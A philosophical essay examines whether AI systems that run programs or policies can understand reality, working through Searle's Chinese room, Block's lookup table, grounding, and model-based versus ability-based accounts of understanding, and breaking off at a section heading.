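# Whether AI systems that execute programs and policies can understand reality

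## The claim, its premises and the accounts of understanding

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems hold conversations, write software and carry out tasks on computers, but people disagree about whether they understand anything of the world that their words and actions concern. This disagreement predates the systems. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a behavioural test. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle argued that no amount of successful behaviour could show whether a machine understands. His Chinese room argument describes a person who answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book, without understanding the questions. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) observe in the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* that the debate has since become less hypothetical, because current systems can pass Turing's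 test and researchers can now study their internal workings as well as their outputs.

The sceptical view has many versions. Most of them draw on the following argument.

1. An AI system only carries out a program or a policy.
2. Carrying out a program or a policy is not by itself understanding.
3. The system's states and words have only the meaning that they borrow from people.
4. Understanding reality takes grounding of the system's own: a connection between its symbols or internal states and the things they are about.
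5. Existing AI systems lack such grounding.

Therefore existing AI systems do not understand reality.

The conclusion follows from premises 4 and 5 alone. If understanding needs grounding and the systems have none, they do not understand. Premises 1 and 2 rule out the reply that a system understands if it performs well enough, and premise 3 gives a reason to believe premise 5. A critic can therefore accept that AI systems run programs, and that running a program is not enough for understanding, and still reject the conclusion. The conclusion covers only existing systems. To show that AI systems *cannot* understand, the argument would need a stronger version of premise 5 that holds for every system anyone could build.

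Recent papers combine these premises in different ways. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) comes close to asserting both premises 4 and 5. Under its "symbol grounding constraint", a system does not represent the meanings of its symbols if its internal representations are tied only to one another, by statistical association, and not to things in the world or in experience. *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (2026) defends a claim similar to premise 4, but about intelligence rather than understanding in general. It is much more optimistic, concluding that a digital agent with no body could acquire the grounding it needs from its environment.

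### Programs, policies and language models

A program is a set of instructions that fixes what a machine does at each step. The word usually suggests instructions written by a person, and van Duijn and colleagues use it this way when they contrast traditional programs, which predictably follow pre-set instructions, with newer systems that learn and behave less predictably. Premise 1 needs a broader sense that also covers neural networks. Nobody writes the rules by which a neural network answers a question. Engineers write a training procedure that adjusts the network's weights, which are billions of numbers, until the network does well at its task. The trained network still performs a definite series of arithmetical operations, so it also executes a program, one found by training.

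The term "policy" comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards. An agent observes the state of its environment and acts; the environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward. The policy, written $\pi$, is the function that maps each state to an action. When a neural network computes the policy, researchers write $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights. More generally, a policy is a rule that maps what a system has observed so far, and any goal it has been given, to its next action. A thermostat that switches the heating on below 19 degrees has a policy in this sense.

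A policy specifies which action a system takes in each situation, and a program is how the machine gets from the situation to the action. Different programs can therefore implement the same policy. One might look the action up in a stored list, while another calculates it from a few principles. Saying that a system "just follows a policy" doesn't specify how it arrives at its actions, which is what matters in most accounts of understanding.

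A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next token (a word or part of one) and usually trained further on feedback. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) describes it as a complicated function from text to probabilities. The network turns the input into lists of numbers, passes these through many layers of calculation and returns a probability for every possible next token.

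Such a model may not look like something that acts, but *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains how to see it as a policy. The state is all the text so far, the action is the choice of the next token, and the environment responds by adding that token to the page. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) sets this out formally:

$$s_t = (x, y_{<t}), \qquad a_t = y_t, \qquad a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s_t).$$

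Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_{<t}$ is the sequence of tokens the model has produced before step $t$, and the last expression means that the model draws its next token at random according to the probabilities the policy assigns in that state. Suppose the prompt reads "A stone that falls for two seconds drops about". The policy might give a high probability to "20", a lower one to "twenty" and a tiny one to "purple". The model draws "20" and appends it to the text, and the longer text is the new state. This repeats until the model draws a marker that ends the response. In reinforcement learning, every step before the last has a reward of zero, and the complete response then gets a score. Training shifts the weights so that high-scoring sequences become more probable. The model's output probabilities are already a policy, so no one has to build a separate one.

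A reasoning model is a language model that developers have trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) represents the process as $T, A = \mathcal{M}(x, C)$, where the model $\mathcal{M}$ takes a prompt $x$ and a context $C$ and produces a line of reasoning $T$ and an answer $A$. Users can also get steps from an ordinary language model by asking for them in the prompt. The steps include guesses, calculations, corrections and checks. *Think Less, Locally* (2026) describes the model as able to continue or conclude after each step, based on the problem and everything it has written so far. A reasoning model is therefore still a policy over tokens, but its state fills up with its own intermediate steps, so it does far more calculation between the question and the answer.

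Premise 1 is nearly undeniable if one leaves out the word "only", but that word makes it a much bigger claim. An online essay, *The algorithm isn't doing X, it's just doing Y*, uses a phone as its example. The phone is made of particles, but one can also describe patches of magnetised material in it and read them as ones and zeros. The same string of ones and zeros might represent a whole number, a date, a word or a neural network. It is true that the phone consists only of moving particles, but this does not show that it does no arithmetic. Similarly, a correct description of a system as a program does not by itself rule out another description on which it understands. Queloz and Beckmann add that the mathematical description is too coarse for anyone who has to rely on a model, because it fits a sound diagnosis and a ludicrous one equally well.

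The phone example also supports the sceptic. If nothing in the phone's physical state determines whether a string of bits stands for a date or a word, something else must, and the obvious candidates are the people who use the phone. Premise 3 is based on this idea.

### Two senses of "original"

People who doubt that AI systems understand often say that nothing in these systems is original. This can mean two things, and switching between the two meanings causes much confusion.

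In one sense the word concerns meaning. Philosophers call the property of being about something *intentionality*. A road sign means "stop" only because drivers and lawmakers treat it that way, so its intentionality is called derived. A driver's thought that she should stop seems to be about stopping without anyone having to interpret it, and intentionality of this kind is called original. Premise 3 uses the word in this sense.

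In the other sense, "original" describes knowledge that a system worked out itself instead of taking it from others. Ada Lovelace denied in the 1840s that Charles Babbage's planned computing engine would have this kind of originality.

Either kind can occur without the other. A pupil who repeats from a textbook that iron rusts in damp air is reusing what others found, yet she means iron by "iron". A program that searches through millions of cases might find a pattern in the prime numbers that no mathematician had noticed. The result would be new, but a defender of premise 3 could still insist that the digits on the printout are about numbers only for the people who read them. Discoveries by AI systems therefore do not refute premise 3, and a proof that all machine meaning is borrowed would not show that machines discover nothing.

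*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) rejects the division of meaning into borrowed and original, for both brains and computers. On its definition, a system's states are about a domain if the system contains a finite structure that generates correct and independent outputs across that domain, and trained language models qualify. The paper counts the existence of such a structure as *knowing*. It treats the structure's origin as a question about *understanding*, which it does not claim to have explained.

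### Falling objects and four accounts of understanding

Nothing so far defines understanding. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that debates about whether AI systems understand stem more from different assumptions about what understanding requires than from disagreement over the facts. Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026) try to make those assumptions explicit in *Machine understanding*, a review by cognitive scientists, a philosopher and a computer scientist. They start from the common idea that to understand something is to see how its parts fit together. Theories of understanding differ beyond that point, and they use two imaginary systems to classify them.

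Both systems receive a number of seconds and return the distance that an object falls in that time. LOOK-UP contains a lookup table, a stored list of inputs with an output for each. Its entries are observations of how far an object fell in one second, in two seconds and so on. EQUATION calculates the distance from Newtonian physics:

$$d = 0.5 \times g \times t^2,$$

where $t$ is the time and $g$ the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared near the Earth's surface. For two seconds that gives 19.6 metres, and for three seconds 44.1. The formula ignores air resistance. The recorded falls took place in real air, so EQUATION can be less accurate than LOOK-UP on the times that the table contains. On one and the same test LOOK-UP gets 83% of the answers right and EQUATION 76%.

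Two fictional scientists accept these figures but disagree about what they imply. Dr Benchmark thinks that test performance is at least part of understanding, and credits LOOK-UP with the deeper understanding of falling objects. Dr Decode prefers EQUATION because its internal structure captures something about how the data came about. Who is right depends on which account of understanding one adopts. Chen and colleagues distinguish two core accounts, one based on internal models and the other on abilities. They also distinguish two requirements that can be added to either account, one about causal history and the other about experience.

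**Internal models.** On a model-based account, understanding consists in a system's internal properties, such as its representations or algorithms. Often the relevant property is a world model, an internal structure that mirrors the parts and workings of some domain and on which the system's behaviour depends. On this account, EQUATION has a better claim to understanding than LOOK-UP, even when they give identical answers, because it explicitly represents how distance depends on time, while LOOK-UP has only separate pairs of numbers. However, EQUATION's formula is strictly false of objects that fall through air, and philosophers disagree about whether the representations that make up someone's understanding have to be true. Those who think they need not be point to the frictionless planes and perfectly rational agents that help scientists understand real cases. A more general worry is that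 a system might have the right structure without using it properly. If a person's brain encoded Newton's law of gravitation but she misapplied the law whenever she needed it, few would say that she understood it.

**Abilities.** That worry leads to the ability-based account, on which understanding consists in what a system can do. The account has respectable precedents, including Ludwig Wittgenstein's idea that the meaning of a word is its use. It also fits the way most AI researchers work, which is to give a system a set of test questions (a benchmark) and report the score. Researchers rarely care about the test items for their own sake. They want to know how the system copes with cases it has not met. LOOK-UP would win if the ability in question were simply the ability to pass this test, but EQUATION generalises better. Asked for the distance after 2.5 seconds, EQUATION returns 30.6 metres,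 while LOOK-UP returns nothing if its entries are for whole seconds. Measured by generalisation, EQUATION has an understanding that LOOK-UP lacks, so we can use the ability-based account to rule out the lookup table without looking inside it. But it is hard to tell which ability a set of successes reveals. EQUATION's good results in a vacuum might show some understanding of falling objects in general, or only of medium-sized objects in a vacuum.

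An etiology-based, or **causal history**, requirement adds that the internal model or the ability must have come about in the right way, through contact with the thing understood. Chen and colleagues describe an image classifier that sorts a picture into "class 949". That label is about strawberries because the training images in the class were photographs of strawberries, and the human labellers had strawberries in mind. The same researchers also describe an AI therapist that has had long conversations with a patient called Alex. Conversations with a different Alex, whom the system has never met, would have left it in exactly the same internal state. Anyone inclined to say that it understands the first Alex and not the second is relying on history, since nothing else differs.

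History gives a mixed result for the falling objects. If LOOK-UP's entries are real measurements, they connect it directly to real falls, air resistance included. But that connection supports only a narrow claim about those objects in those settings, which is not enough to credit the table with understanding gravity. The example does not specify where EQUATION came from, but the formula works so well that measurements of the world presumably shaped it. If so, its history could support a broader claim about gravity or Newton's laws.

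Premise 4, that understanding requires a system to have its own grounding, is in most versions a historical requirement of this kind, which makes it controversial. On a purely model-based or purely ability-based account, a system with the right structure or range of performance understands its subject, however it acquired them. Chen and colleagues also report that, as far as they know, nobody has developed the historical approach into a general account of understanding. Its most explicit defences concern the understanding of language. A defender of the numbered argument therefore needs a reason to extend the requirement from understanding language to understanding reality in general.

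The last candidate is a phenomenology-based requirement, which holds that understanding sometimes depends on what something feels like. In an example the reviewers borrow from the philosopher Stephen Turner, a mother tells her thirteen-year-old daughter that she does not yet know what love is. The mother means that the girl has not felt love, not that she misuses the word. The requirement looks plausible for love and grief but much less so for free fall, and it gives no ready way to rank EQUATION and LOOK-UP. People also often feel that they understand when they do not. Chen and colleagues suggest that experience may matter as a cause. Perhaps one can only build an internal model of love by having been in love, in which case the understanding would be the model, not the feeling.

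### What constitutes understanding and what is evidence of it

Dr Benchmark and Dr Decode disagree about the role of a test score as well as about which system to prefer. Dr Benchmark thinks the score partly constitutes understanding, while Dr Decode treats it as evidence of something else. A score can only be part of understanding on an ability-based account. If understanding is a matter of internal structure, even a perfect score is indirect evidence.

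The same score can also be good evidence in one case and poor evidence in another. Law students take the bar exam because a high mark usually accompanies relevant knowledge, some experience and the capacity to handle new cases. Chen and colleagues cite a result in which GPT-4, a language model from 2023, scored within the top 10%. GPT-4 had no experience of legal practice, and its mark may not reflect the capacity to generalise that the exam measures in people. Inferring from the mark whether it had legal understanding requires a further assumption about what the mark indicates in a machine.

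Queloz and Beckmann give a reason to be careful with that assumption. In people, the capacities that make up understanding tend to occur together. Someone who can explain a disease can usually also diagnose it and predict its course, so it is natural to attribute these abilities to a single source. Inside language models, Queloz and Beckmann argue, research has found many mechanisms of uneven quality that work in parallel and add to, duplicate or drown out one another. They compare the model to a jury whose members change daily and leave notes on a shared table for the next panel, and which must still return one verdict. A good answer may therefore come from a patchwork of shortcuts, and a model may give a bad answer despite having a sound procedure, because other mechanisms drowned it out. Getting this wrong has practical consequences for people such as a doctor with an unusual case, who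 cannot tell from a model's 95% on a medical benchmark whether to believe what it says about this patient.

Other kinds of evidence can narrow the gap. Van Duijn and colleagues distinguish three levels of evidence, using a story in which someone moves Maxi's chocolate from the blue cupboard to the green one while he is out. At the behavioural level, researchers ask the model where Maxi will look. A correct answer might reflect a grasp of Maxi's false belief, or the story might have been in the model's training text. At the representational level, researchers use a probe, a small classifier trained to read a given fact off the network's internal activity, to test whether the model encodes where Maxi thinks the chocolate is separately from where it is. The model might encode this information without using it, so at the mechanistic level researchers change the encoded belief and see whether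 the answer changes too. Van Duijn and colleagues consider this the strongest evidence for claims about machine cognition, and also the scarcest, partly because it requires access to a model's weights.

### Which system, what target, and how well

Chen and colleagues recommend stating every claim about machine understanding as "S understands T", with both the system S and the target T specified. The conclusion of the numbered argument specifies neither very precisely.

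"AI system" can mean a *base system*, such as language models as a class; a *trained system*, one particular model with its weights frozen; an *embedded system*, a trained model with access to tools, a database or human hints; or a *distributed system*, in which the model and its resources count as one unit. Whether an AI system can understand reality may depend on which of these is meant. Van Duijn and colleagues define an agentic language model as a model plus a harness, the surrounding software that builds its prompts, calls tools, keeps track of memory and runs it in a loop. They describe models that failed to coordinate in the card game Hanabi but played reasonably once explicit reasoning and checking steps were added. Some philosophers similarly say that a notebook its owner reliably consults is part of how she thinks. Premise 5 could therefore be true of a bare model and false of the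 same model with a camera and a search tool. Commercial products make these distinctions harder to apply, because what a company sells as one model may pass each query to one of several.

The target matters as much. "Reality" is too large to test, and a system can do well on one target but fail on a closely related one. In the Harvard Gazette's *Does AI understand?* (2025), the researcher Keyon Vafa describes a model that he and his colleagues trained on street directions in Manhattan. It gave accurate routes 99% of the time, but the street map the team reconstructed from its answers had invented roads and paths that leapt across Central Park. The model does very well if T is the way from one corner to another, at least by an ability-based standard, but badly if T is the layout of Manhattan. Vafa concludes that such systems lack a stable understanding of reality, but his evidence is that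 the model's picture is incoherent, which is a different fault from lacking a connection to the world.

Understanding comes in degrees. *Better Understanding, Understanding Better* (Wei, 2026) gives the example of why the Earth orbits the Sun. A child who says that the Sun's gravity keeps the Earth going round may count as understanding why in a classroom but not in a university seminar, and a student who passes in the seminar may not pass among astrophysicists. The child understands just as much in the seminar as in the classroom, but the standard is higher. Knowledge does not usually work like this. A child who has been told that faulty wiring caused a fire can simply know that it did, even if she can't explain how.

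Wei builds a formal logic around this point. The formula $U_i^{\tau}\varphi$ means that agent $i$ meets standard $\tau$ for understanding why $\varphi$ is the case, and $(i \succ j)\varphi$ means that $i$ understands it better than $j$ does. Level 1 is a minimal explanatory foothold, level 2 is ordinary understanding, and a typical scientist's understanding is at some higher finite level. Ideal understanding means meeting every finite level. Whoever meets a higher standard also meets the lower ones. The logic does not determine what makes one standard higher than another, and the four accounts differ on this too. On a model-based account, a system that represents Newton's laws understands the planets more deeply than one that represents only Kepler's, since Kepler's laws follow from Newton's. On an ability-based account, deeper understanding would mean success across a wider range of cases.

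If understanding comes in degrees, the conclusion that these systems "do not understand" is ambiguous. It could mean that they have no understanding at all, or that they understand less than people expect of an expert, which is far easier to support. A defender of the argument can reply that grounding is all or nothing, so a system without any grounding has no understanding at all. Chen and colleagues' treatment of causal history counts against this reply. Connections to a thing can be more or less numerous, direct and accurate, and a system that learned about strawberries from pictures and text plausibly understands them better than one that learned from text alone. If they are right, premise 5 needs to specify how much grounding a system must have before it counts as having any of its own.

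## Whether running a program can amount to understanding

The best-known argument for premise 2 is the Chinese room. Searle used it in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) against what he called "strong AI", the view that a suitably programmed computer literally understands things and that its program also explains how people understand them. His example was a program by Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it badly burned and leaves angrily without paying. When asked whether the man ate the hamburger, the program could answer that he did not, even though that isn't stated in the story. It could do so because its programmers had given it a "script", a stored representation of what usually happens in restaurants.

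Searle imagined carrying out the program himself. He sits in a locked room and knows no Chinese. People outside pass him three batches of Chinese writing, along with rules in English for matching symbols to other symbols by their shapes. Without his knowing, they call the batches a script, a story and some questions, and they call the symbols he hands back answers. Eventually the rules become so good, and he follows them so quickly, that his answers look just like a native speaker's. He answers questions about English stories equally well, but he understands the English and none of the Chinese. A computer running the same program has nothing he lacks, so Searle concludes that it has no understanding of the stories at all, not even the partial understanding he has of German.

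### The argument that the room supports

The thought experiment supports one step of a more general argument, which Searle later set out as what the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* calls a "derivation from axioms". The steps are already present in the 1980 paper:

- Programs are purely formal.
- Minds have content.
- Form is not enough for content.

Therefore running a program is not enough for having a mind, or for understanding anything.

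"Formal" means that the rules pick out symbols by shape alone, so a rule for exchanging one squiggle for another works the same way whatever the squiggles stand for. Content is what a mental state is about. The weather makes the belief that it is raining true or false, and people can express that belief in many languages, so no particular shape defines it.

The claims that programs are formal and that minds have content are fairly safe, but the first is about programs, not the machines that run them. A running computer is a physical object, which may also have sensors, users and a history. Searle accepts that a digital computer could think, because people can think and people are "the instantiations of any number of computer programs". He denies only that anything could understand *solely* because it runs the right program. This is premise 2 of the numbered argument, and it is much weaker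 than the claim that no AI system understands. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* distinguishes the conclusion that programming cannot produce real understanding from the broader conclusion that human minds are not computational systems at all. The broader conclusion needs more support than the Chinese room argument gives it. Searle says the idea that programs play a part in how people understand English looks incredible, but that he has not shown it to be false.

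The argument depends mainly on the claim that form is not enough for content. The room is supposed to have all of the form and none of the content, so the argument works only if there really is no understanding in the room.

### The systems reply

Researchers at Berkeley told Searle that the understanding belongs to the whole system, which includes the man, the rule book, the scratch paper and the stock of Chinese symbols. They argued that the man is just one component, like the processor in a computer.

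Searle replies that the man could memorise the rules and the symbols, do every calculation in his head and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Searle infers that the system wouldn't either, because it would be just a part of him.

That inference is invalid as it stands. One computer can simulate another, and the simulated machine may open files that the host's software cannot read, even though every step of the simulation happens in the host. Similarly, the memorised system might understand Chinese in a way that the man cannot draw on when he thinks in English. If someone asks him in Chinese whether the customer ate the hamburger, he answers correctly in Chinese, but he has no idea what the conversation was about when someone asks him in English. This is what one would expect if he had two sets of abilities that barely interacted.

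Searle considers this version too, and says that the two subsystems are not remotely alike, because the English one knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only which squiggle follows which. But this describes what the man knows about the Chinese symbols, and his critics have already said that the man's knowledge doesn't settle the question. Searle's stronger objection is that they give no independent reason to credit the subsystem with understanding. They point to its inputs, outputs and program, but the dispute is about whether these are sufficient. He adds that by their standard a stomach would understand things, since one can describe digestion as information processing. This comparison is less convincing, because someone could pair the states of a stomach with answers in Chinese only by working out the answers first, whereas the rule book produces correct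 answers that its user could not have worked out.

Neither side has shown whether the system understands. This weakens Searle's position more than his critics', because the room was his evidence that form is not enough for understanding. The man's two languages do still differ, since he can pick a hamburger off a tray when someone asks him in English but not when they ask in Chinese. His Chinese lacks a connection to the world, which the cameras and limbs in the robot reply are meant to supply.

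### The brain-simulator reply

Suppose instead that the program copies the firing of every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain as she reads a story and answers questions about it. If the machine running the program understands nothing, it is hard to say what the speaker has that the machine lacks.

Searle responds by replacing the computer with water pipes. The man looks up which valves to turn, each connection between pipes corresponds to a synapse, and the Chinese answer comes out at the far end. Searle finds it absurd to say that the man and the pipes together understand Chinese. He thinks the program simulates the wrong thing, because it reproduces the pattern of firings but not the causal powers by which a brain produces understanding. He compares it to a simulated rainstorm, which doesn't make anyone wet.

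Whether Searle's comparison with a simulated rainstorm works depends on what kind of thing understanding is. Rain consists of water, so a process without water isn't rain. Calculation seems different, since a simulated pocket calculator gives real sums. Searle would deny this, because he thinks a computer that prints "4" has no idea that the symbol means four. But then the rainstorm illustrates his position without giving it independent support. He also doesn't say which properties of neurons matter. He allows that Martians made of other stuff might understand, and calls this an empirical question, but nobody can test a machine for the brain's causal powers without knowing what they are. His reply therefore depends on a further claim, which may be true but which the Chinese room argument doesn't establish, that understanding depends on something in the brain beyond the organisation of its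 activity.

### Intuitions about a slow man with a small book

Both exchanges rest on a judgement about an imagined case, and Searle's description, which suggests a man with a ledger and some scratch paper, may distort that judgement. A language model with 100 billion weights does roughly one multiplication and one addition per weight for each token, or 200 billion operations. A man who did one operation per second without sleeping would need more than 6,000 years to produce one token and about 127,000 years to produce a twenty-token answer. Few people can have reliable intuitions about such a process.

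In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block warns that such intuitions are too easy to manipulate. He had described a robot whose "brain" was an army of people, and William Lycan objected that its apparent lack of a mind was an illusion of scale. If you shrank to the size of a molecule and stood inside someone's sensory cortex, nothing in the bouncing molecules would suggest that anyone was having an experience. Block thinks that a version with a single operator, like Searle's room, avoids this objection. Even so, he rejects Searle's general conclusion. He holds that some symbol-manipulating systems of this kind are intelligent, namely those in which the causal relations among states mirror those among our mental states.

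Searle could answer that a faster, larger program still only manipulates symbols by their form. But a brain can understand Chinese even though none of its billions of neurons does. The point about scale weakens the evidence for Searle's premise, but it gives no reason to think that a large, fast program understands.

### Whether enough syntax yields semantics

William Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher, offers such a reason. His theory of *syntactic semantics* starts from the fact that external objects, such as hamburgers, are not inside anyone's head. In *Has AI Succeeded?*, Rapaport (2026) says that a thinking system needs internal representatives of these objects. A person might represent a hamburger with a pattern of neural activity. The word "hamburger" has an internal representative too, so linking the word to its meaning means relating two internal items. Rapaport counts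 relations among the items of a single system as syntax, and computers can have such relations.

The theory also includes a regress argument. People understand one domain through another that they already understand, as when a beginner learns a French word from its English translation. This chain cannot go on forever, so a person must understand some domain directly, through the relations among its own parts. If that basic understanding is syntactic, syntax is enough for understanding.

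An obvious objection is that Rapaport has changed the meaning of "syntax". His thinker has internal items that already stand for things, unlike the uninterpreted squiggles given to Searle's man. Rapaport argues that Helen Keller, who lost her sight and hearing in infancy, was in a sort of Chinese room and escaped from it by learning language. But Keller could feel water on her hand while her teacher spelled the word into her palm, and the man in the room has nothing comparable. Rapaport's defenders can reply that her sensations were also just internal states, none of them labelled "water". This is a good reply, but it doesn't explain what made those states about water.

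The theory is more plausible for some kinds of meaning than for others. Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, distinguishes inferential from referential semantics. The inferential meaning of "burned" includes the step from "the hamburger is burned" to "the hamburger is not raw", and relations among symbols could plausibly supply this kind of meaning. It is less clear how those relations could determine which things in the world a word refers to.

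In January 2026, Rapaport judged that language models lacked some of what they need for understanding, including motives of their own and an explicit model of the world. He presented his list as a set of research goals and cautioned that it might already be out of date.

### Block's lookup table

Searle's argument covers all programs, whereas Block's most famous example concerns a single bad one. Programmers list every typed conversation that fits in an hour and in which one party always replies sensibly. To keep that party's personality consistent, they might write the answers that Block's Aunt Bertha would give. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints its second sentence. After the judge replies, the machine picks from the conversations that begin with all three sentences, prints the fourth, and so on.

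The machine would give sensible answers throughout any one-hour Turing test, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of it. Block compares the machine to a man called Jones who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The brilliance of these games is not evidence that Jones himself is brilliant.

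Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it. He doesn't require that processing to be human, since Martians who behaved as we do could be intelligent even if their minds worked quite differently. The table example counts against a purely ability-based account of understanding. One might object that the table's abilities run out after an hour. Block answers that people's abilities run out too, since few could pass a ninety-year Turing test. He concedes that people may have an open-ended capacity if one ignores death and limits on memory, but says that describing this capacity means talking about internal mechanisms again.

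Block therefore supports a weaker version of premise 2 than Searle does. Some programs could give all the right answers without understanding, but it doesn't follow that every program that gives them lacks understanding. Block says that a machine with general mechanisms for learning and solving problems could have its own intelligence, even though people built it.

### Why real systems must compress

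Nobody could build Block's machine. Suppose that a system has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and that each exchange is 100 tokens long. A table with an entry for every possible exchange would need

$$50{,}000^{100} = 5^{100} \times 10^{400} \approx 8 \times 10^{469}$$

entries, or nearly $10^{470}$. The observable universe contains roughly $10^{80}$ atoms. Most of the entries would be gibberish, but removing them doesn't solve the problem. If only ten tokens made sense at each position, there would still be $10^{100}$ exchanges. Block himself mentions an estimate of $10^{1500}$ strings for an hour's conversation, and replies that his machine only has to be logically possible. That is enough for his purpose, which is to refute a definition of intelligence. It is no help to someone who suspects that existing systems are lookup tables.

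A model with a trillion weights may have memorised many passages, but it has too few weights to store a separate reply to everything people might type. To do well across that range, it must compress, using the same weights for vast numbers of inputs and exploiting what they have in common.

Compression alone isn't understanding. A program can compress the file of a Chinese novel by replacing repeated strings with shorter codes, without understanding the plot. It can reproduce the novel but cannot answer questions about it. Compression achieves more when it also gives correct answers in new cases, as EQUATION does for falling objects. On a model-based account, that is at least part of understanding them.

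Block discusses a similar proposal, which the philosopher Daniel Dennett told him he accepted. It defines intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly while avoiding an exponential explosion, in which each extra step multiplies the resources needed. Block points out that anyone who accepts this definition already concedes that internal processing matters. He also suspects that simple tricks could postpone the explosion long enough to pass a realistic test. A small table combined with the stock phrases of ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's 1966 program that imitated a psychotherapist, might be enough.

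Block's other counterexample is a computer that predicts what you would type by calculating the path of every particle in your body. It solves the same equations repeatedly, so it avoids a combinatorial explosion, but Block thinks it merely mimics your thinking. He admits that he hasn't fully argued for this, and the case is much less clear than the lookup table. A simulation that detailed would contain counterparts of the causal relations among your thoughts, so it would come close to meeting Block's own test. Whether a system understands therefore depends on which regularities it has captured and how it uses them, and we can't determine this from the size calculation.

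### Where the competence came from

Yudkowsky (2008), in *GAZP vs. GLUT*, asks how a giant lookup table (the "GLUT" of the title) could come to hold sensible answers. His topic is consciousness, but the reasoning also applies to understanding. Almost every possible table contains nonsense, so a sensible one needs an explanation. If someone calculated its entries from a description of a human brain, the table passes on the results of that calculation, much as a phone passes on a caller's words. If someone made countless random tables and chose a good one, the selection process explains the sensible answers. Yudkowsky thinks a table that was good by pure chance would not be conscious, and Block similarly says his machine would be just as unintelligent if a cosmic accident had produced it.

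The competence of language models comes largely from the people who wrote their training text, but that doesn't show that the models lack it themselves. Yudkowsky anticipates this case with a chatbot that remixes human talk about consciousness, where the original speakers' consciousness explains the talk. A student gets her knowledge of chemistry from teachers and textbooks, and she still understands it. Unlike the phone, she can work things out from what she has learned. The lookup table's answers are all worked out before anyone asks a question. Training does much of a language model's work in advance, but the model still performs billions of operations on each new question, including questions that nobody has asked before.

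### Written rules and learned weights

Schank's team wrote their program by hand, while a language model's program comes from training, but this difference doesn't affect Searle's central claim. Searle says his argument applies to any computer simulation of mental phenomena, whatever the details of the program. The man in the room could work from a book of 100 billion learned numbers, with instructions for multiplying and adding them, and he would still understand no Chinese. Nonzero's *Yes, AIs ‘understand’ things* argues that AI arguably had no semantics in 1980, but that language models do have it because they map words onto meaning. Searle could reply that the numbers a model assigns to words are only more symbols. A machine with the same weights typed in by hand would do the same things in the same way as the trained one, so only an account of understanding that includes causal history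 could treat them differently.

Learning does matter to premise 3. Searle says that the apparent meaning of a computer's symbols exists only in the minds of its programmers and users. Schank's programmers knew which symbols stood for paying a bill. Nobody decided what each weight in a language model would stand for, so its programmers cannot be the source of its meaning in the same way. Searle's explanation has to rely on the users and the people who wrote the training text. Block's complaint about borrowed puns is also harder to make when no programmer composed the reply. And since nobody wrote the rules, researchers have to study the trained network to find out how simple or rich they are.

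### Programs, brains and physical law

Brains obey physical laws at every step, but that alone does not mean they execute a program, since a stone falls without containing any instructions for falling. However, premise 1 needs a broad notion of a program to cover neural networks, and on a broad enough notion brains run programs too. Searle even says that everything is a digital computer, including brains. Rapaport argues similarly that saying a language model predicts the next word is like answering "firing neurons" when someone asks what he is doing. The answer is true, but it leaves out that he is also writing an essay.

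Rapaport argues that AI will fall short of full success only if some essential part of cognition turns out not to be computable, and that no argument that such a part exists has won general acceptance. He sets conscious experience aside as a possible exception. But even if all of cognition is computable, it doesn't follow that a computer could think. Digestion may be computable too, and a computer that simulates digestion doesn't digest anything. Searle can accept that a computer could simulate every step of human thought and still deny that it would be thinking.

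Searle says brains understand because they have causal powers besides those they have as instances of a program. This answer is consistent, but defenders of AI can say something similar, because a computer also has properties that its program doesn't determine, such as what caused its present state and what its outputs bring about. To keep the word "only" in premise 1, a sceptic has to show that none of these properties gives the machine's states any meaning of their own. The Chinese room cannot show this if it shows only that a program is not enough by itself.

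## What a successful policy must contain

Premises 1 and 2 also apply to policies. Some policies react only to what the system observes and contain no picture of what lies behind it. A thermostat, for example, needs no information about the boiler or the weather. Saying that a system "only follows a policy" suggests that it works this way too, but it is less clear whether a policy could succeed at many long and varied tasks without containing anything about how its surroundings work.

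In *Intelligence without representation* (1991), the roboticist Rodney Brooks proposed that the world is its own best model. A robot that can look at the table again doesn't need to remember where the cup was, and Brooks held that all intelligent behaviour could come from such loops of perception and action, without explicit internal representations. If he was right, success is poor evidence that an agent has a world model, and so poor evidence of understanding if understanding requires such a model. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) accepts that later work has largely supported Brooks, because many agents that learn without an explicit model of their environment now cope with a wide range of tasks. It then proves that, under certain conditions, such an agent's policy contains a model anyway.

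### The good regulator theorem

An older theorem seems to show the same thing. In 1970 the cyberneticians Roger Conant and Ross Ashby argued that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. A regulator is anything that keeps a system in a desired condition, as a thermostat keeps a room at a set temperature.

Richens and colleagues object that the proof establishes much less than this. It shows, under strong assumptions, that a regulator which makes its environment as predictable as possible must have a deterministic policy, one that always gives the same action in the same state. Conant and Ashby count this mapping from states to actions as the model, but it may be a constant function, which gives the same action in every state. Suppose the task is to keep a windowless room dark. Leaving the lamp off is a perfect policy whatever happens in the room, but nobody could use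 it to predict anything that happens there. A theorem that counts this policy as a model doesn't establish whether capable systems have models in any useful sense.

### Agents, goals and failure rates

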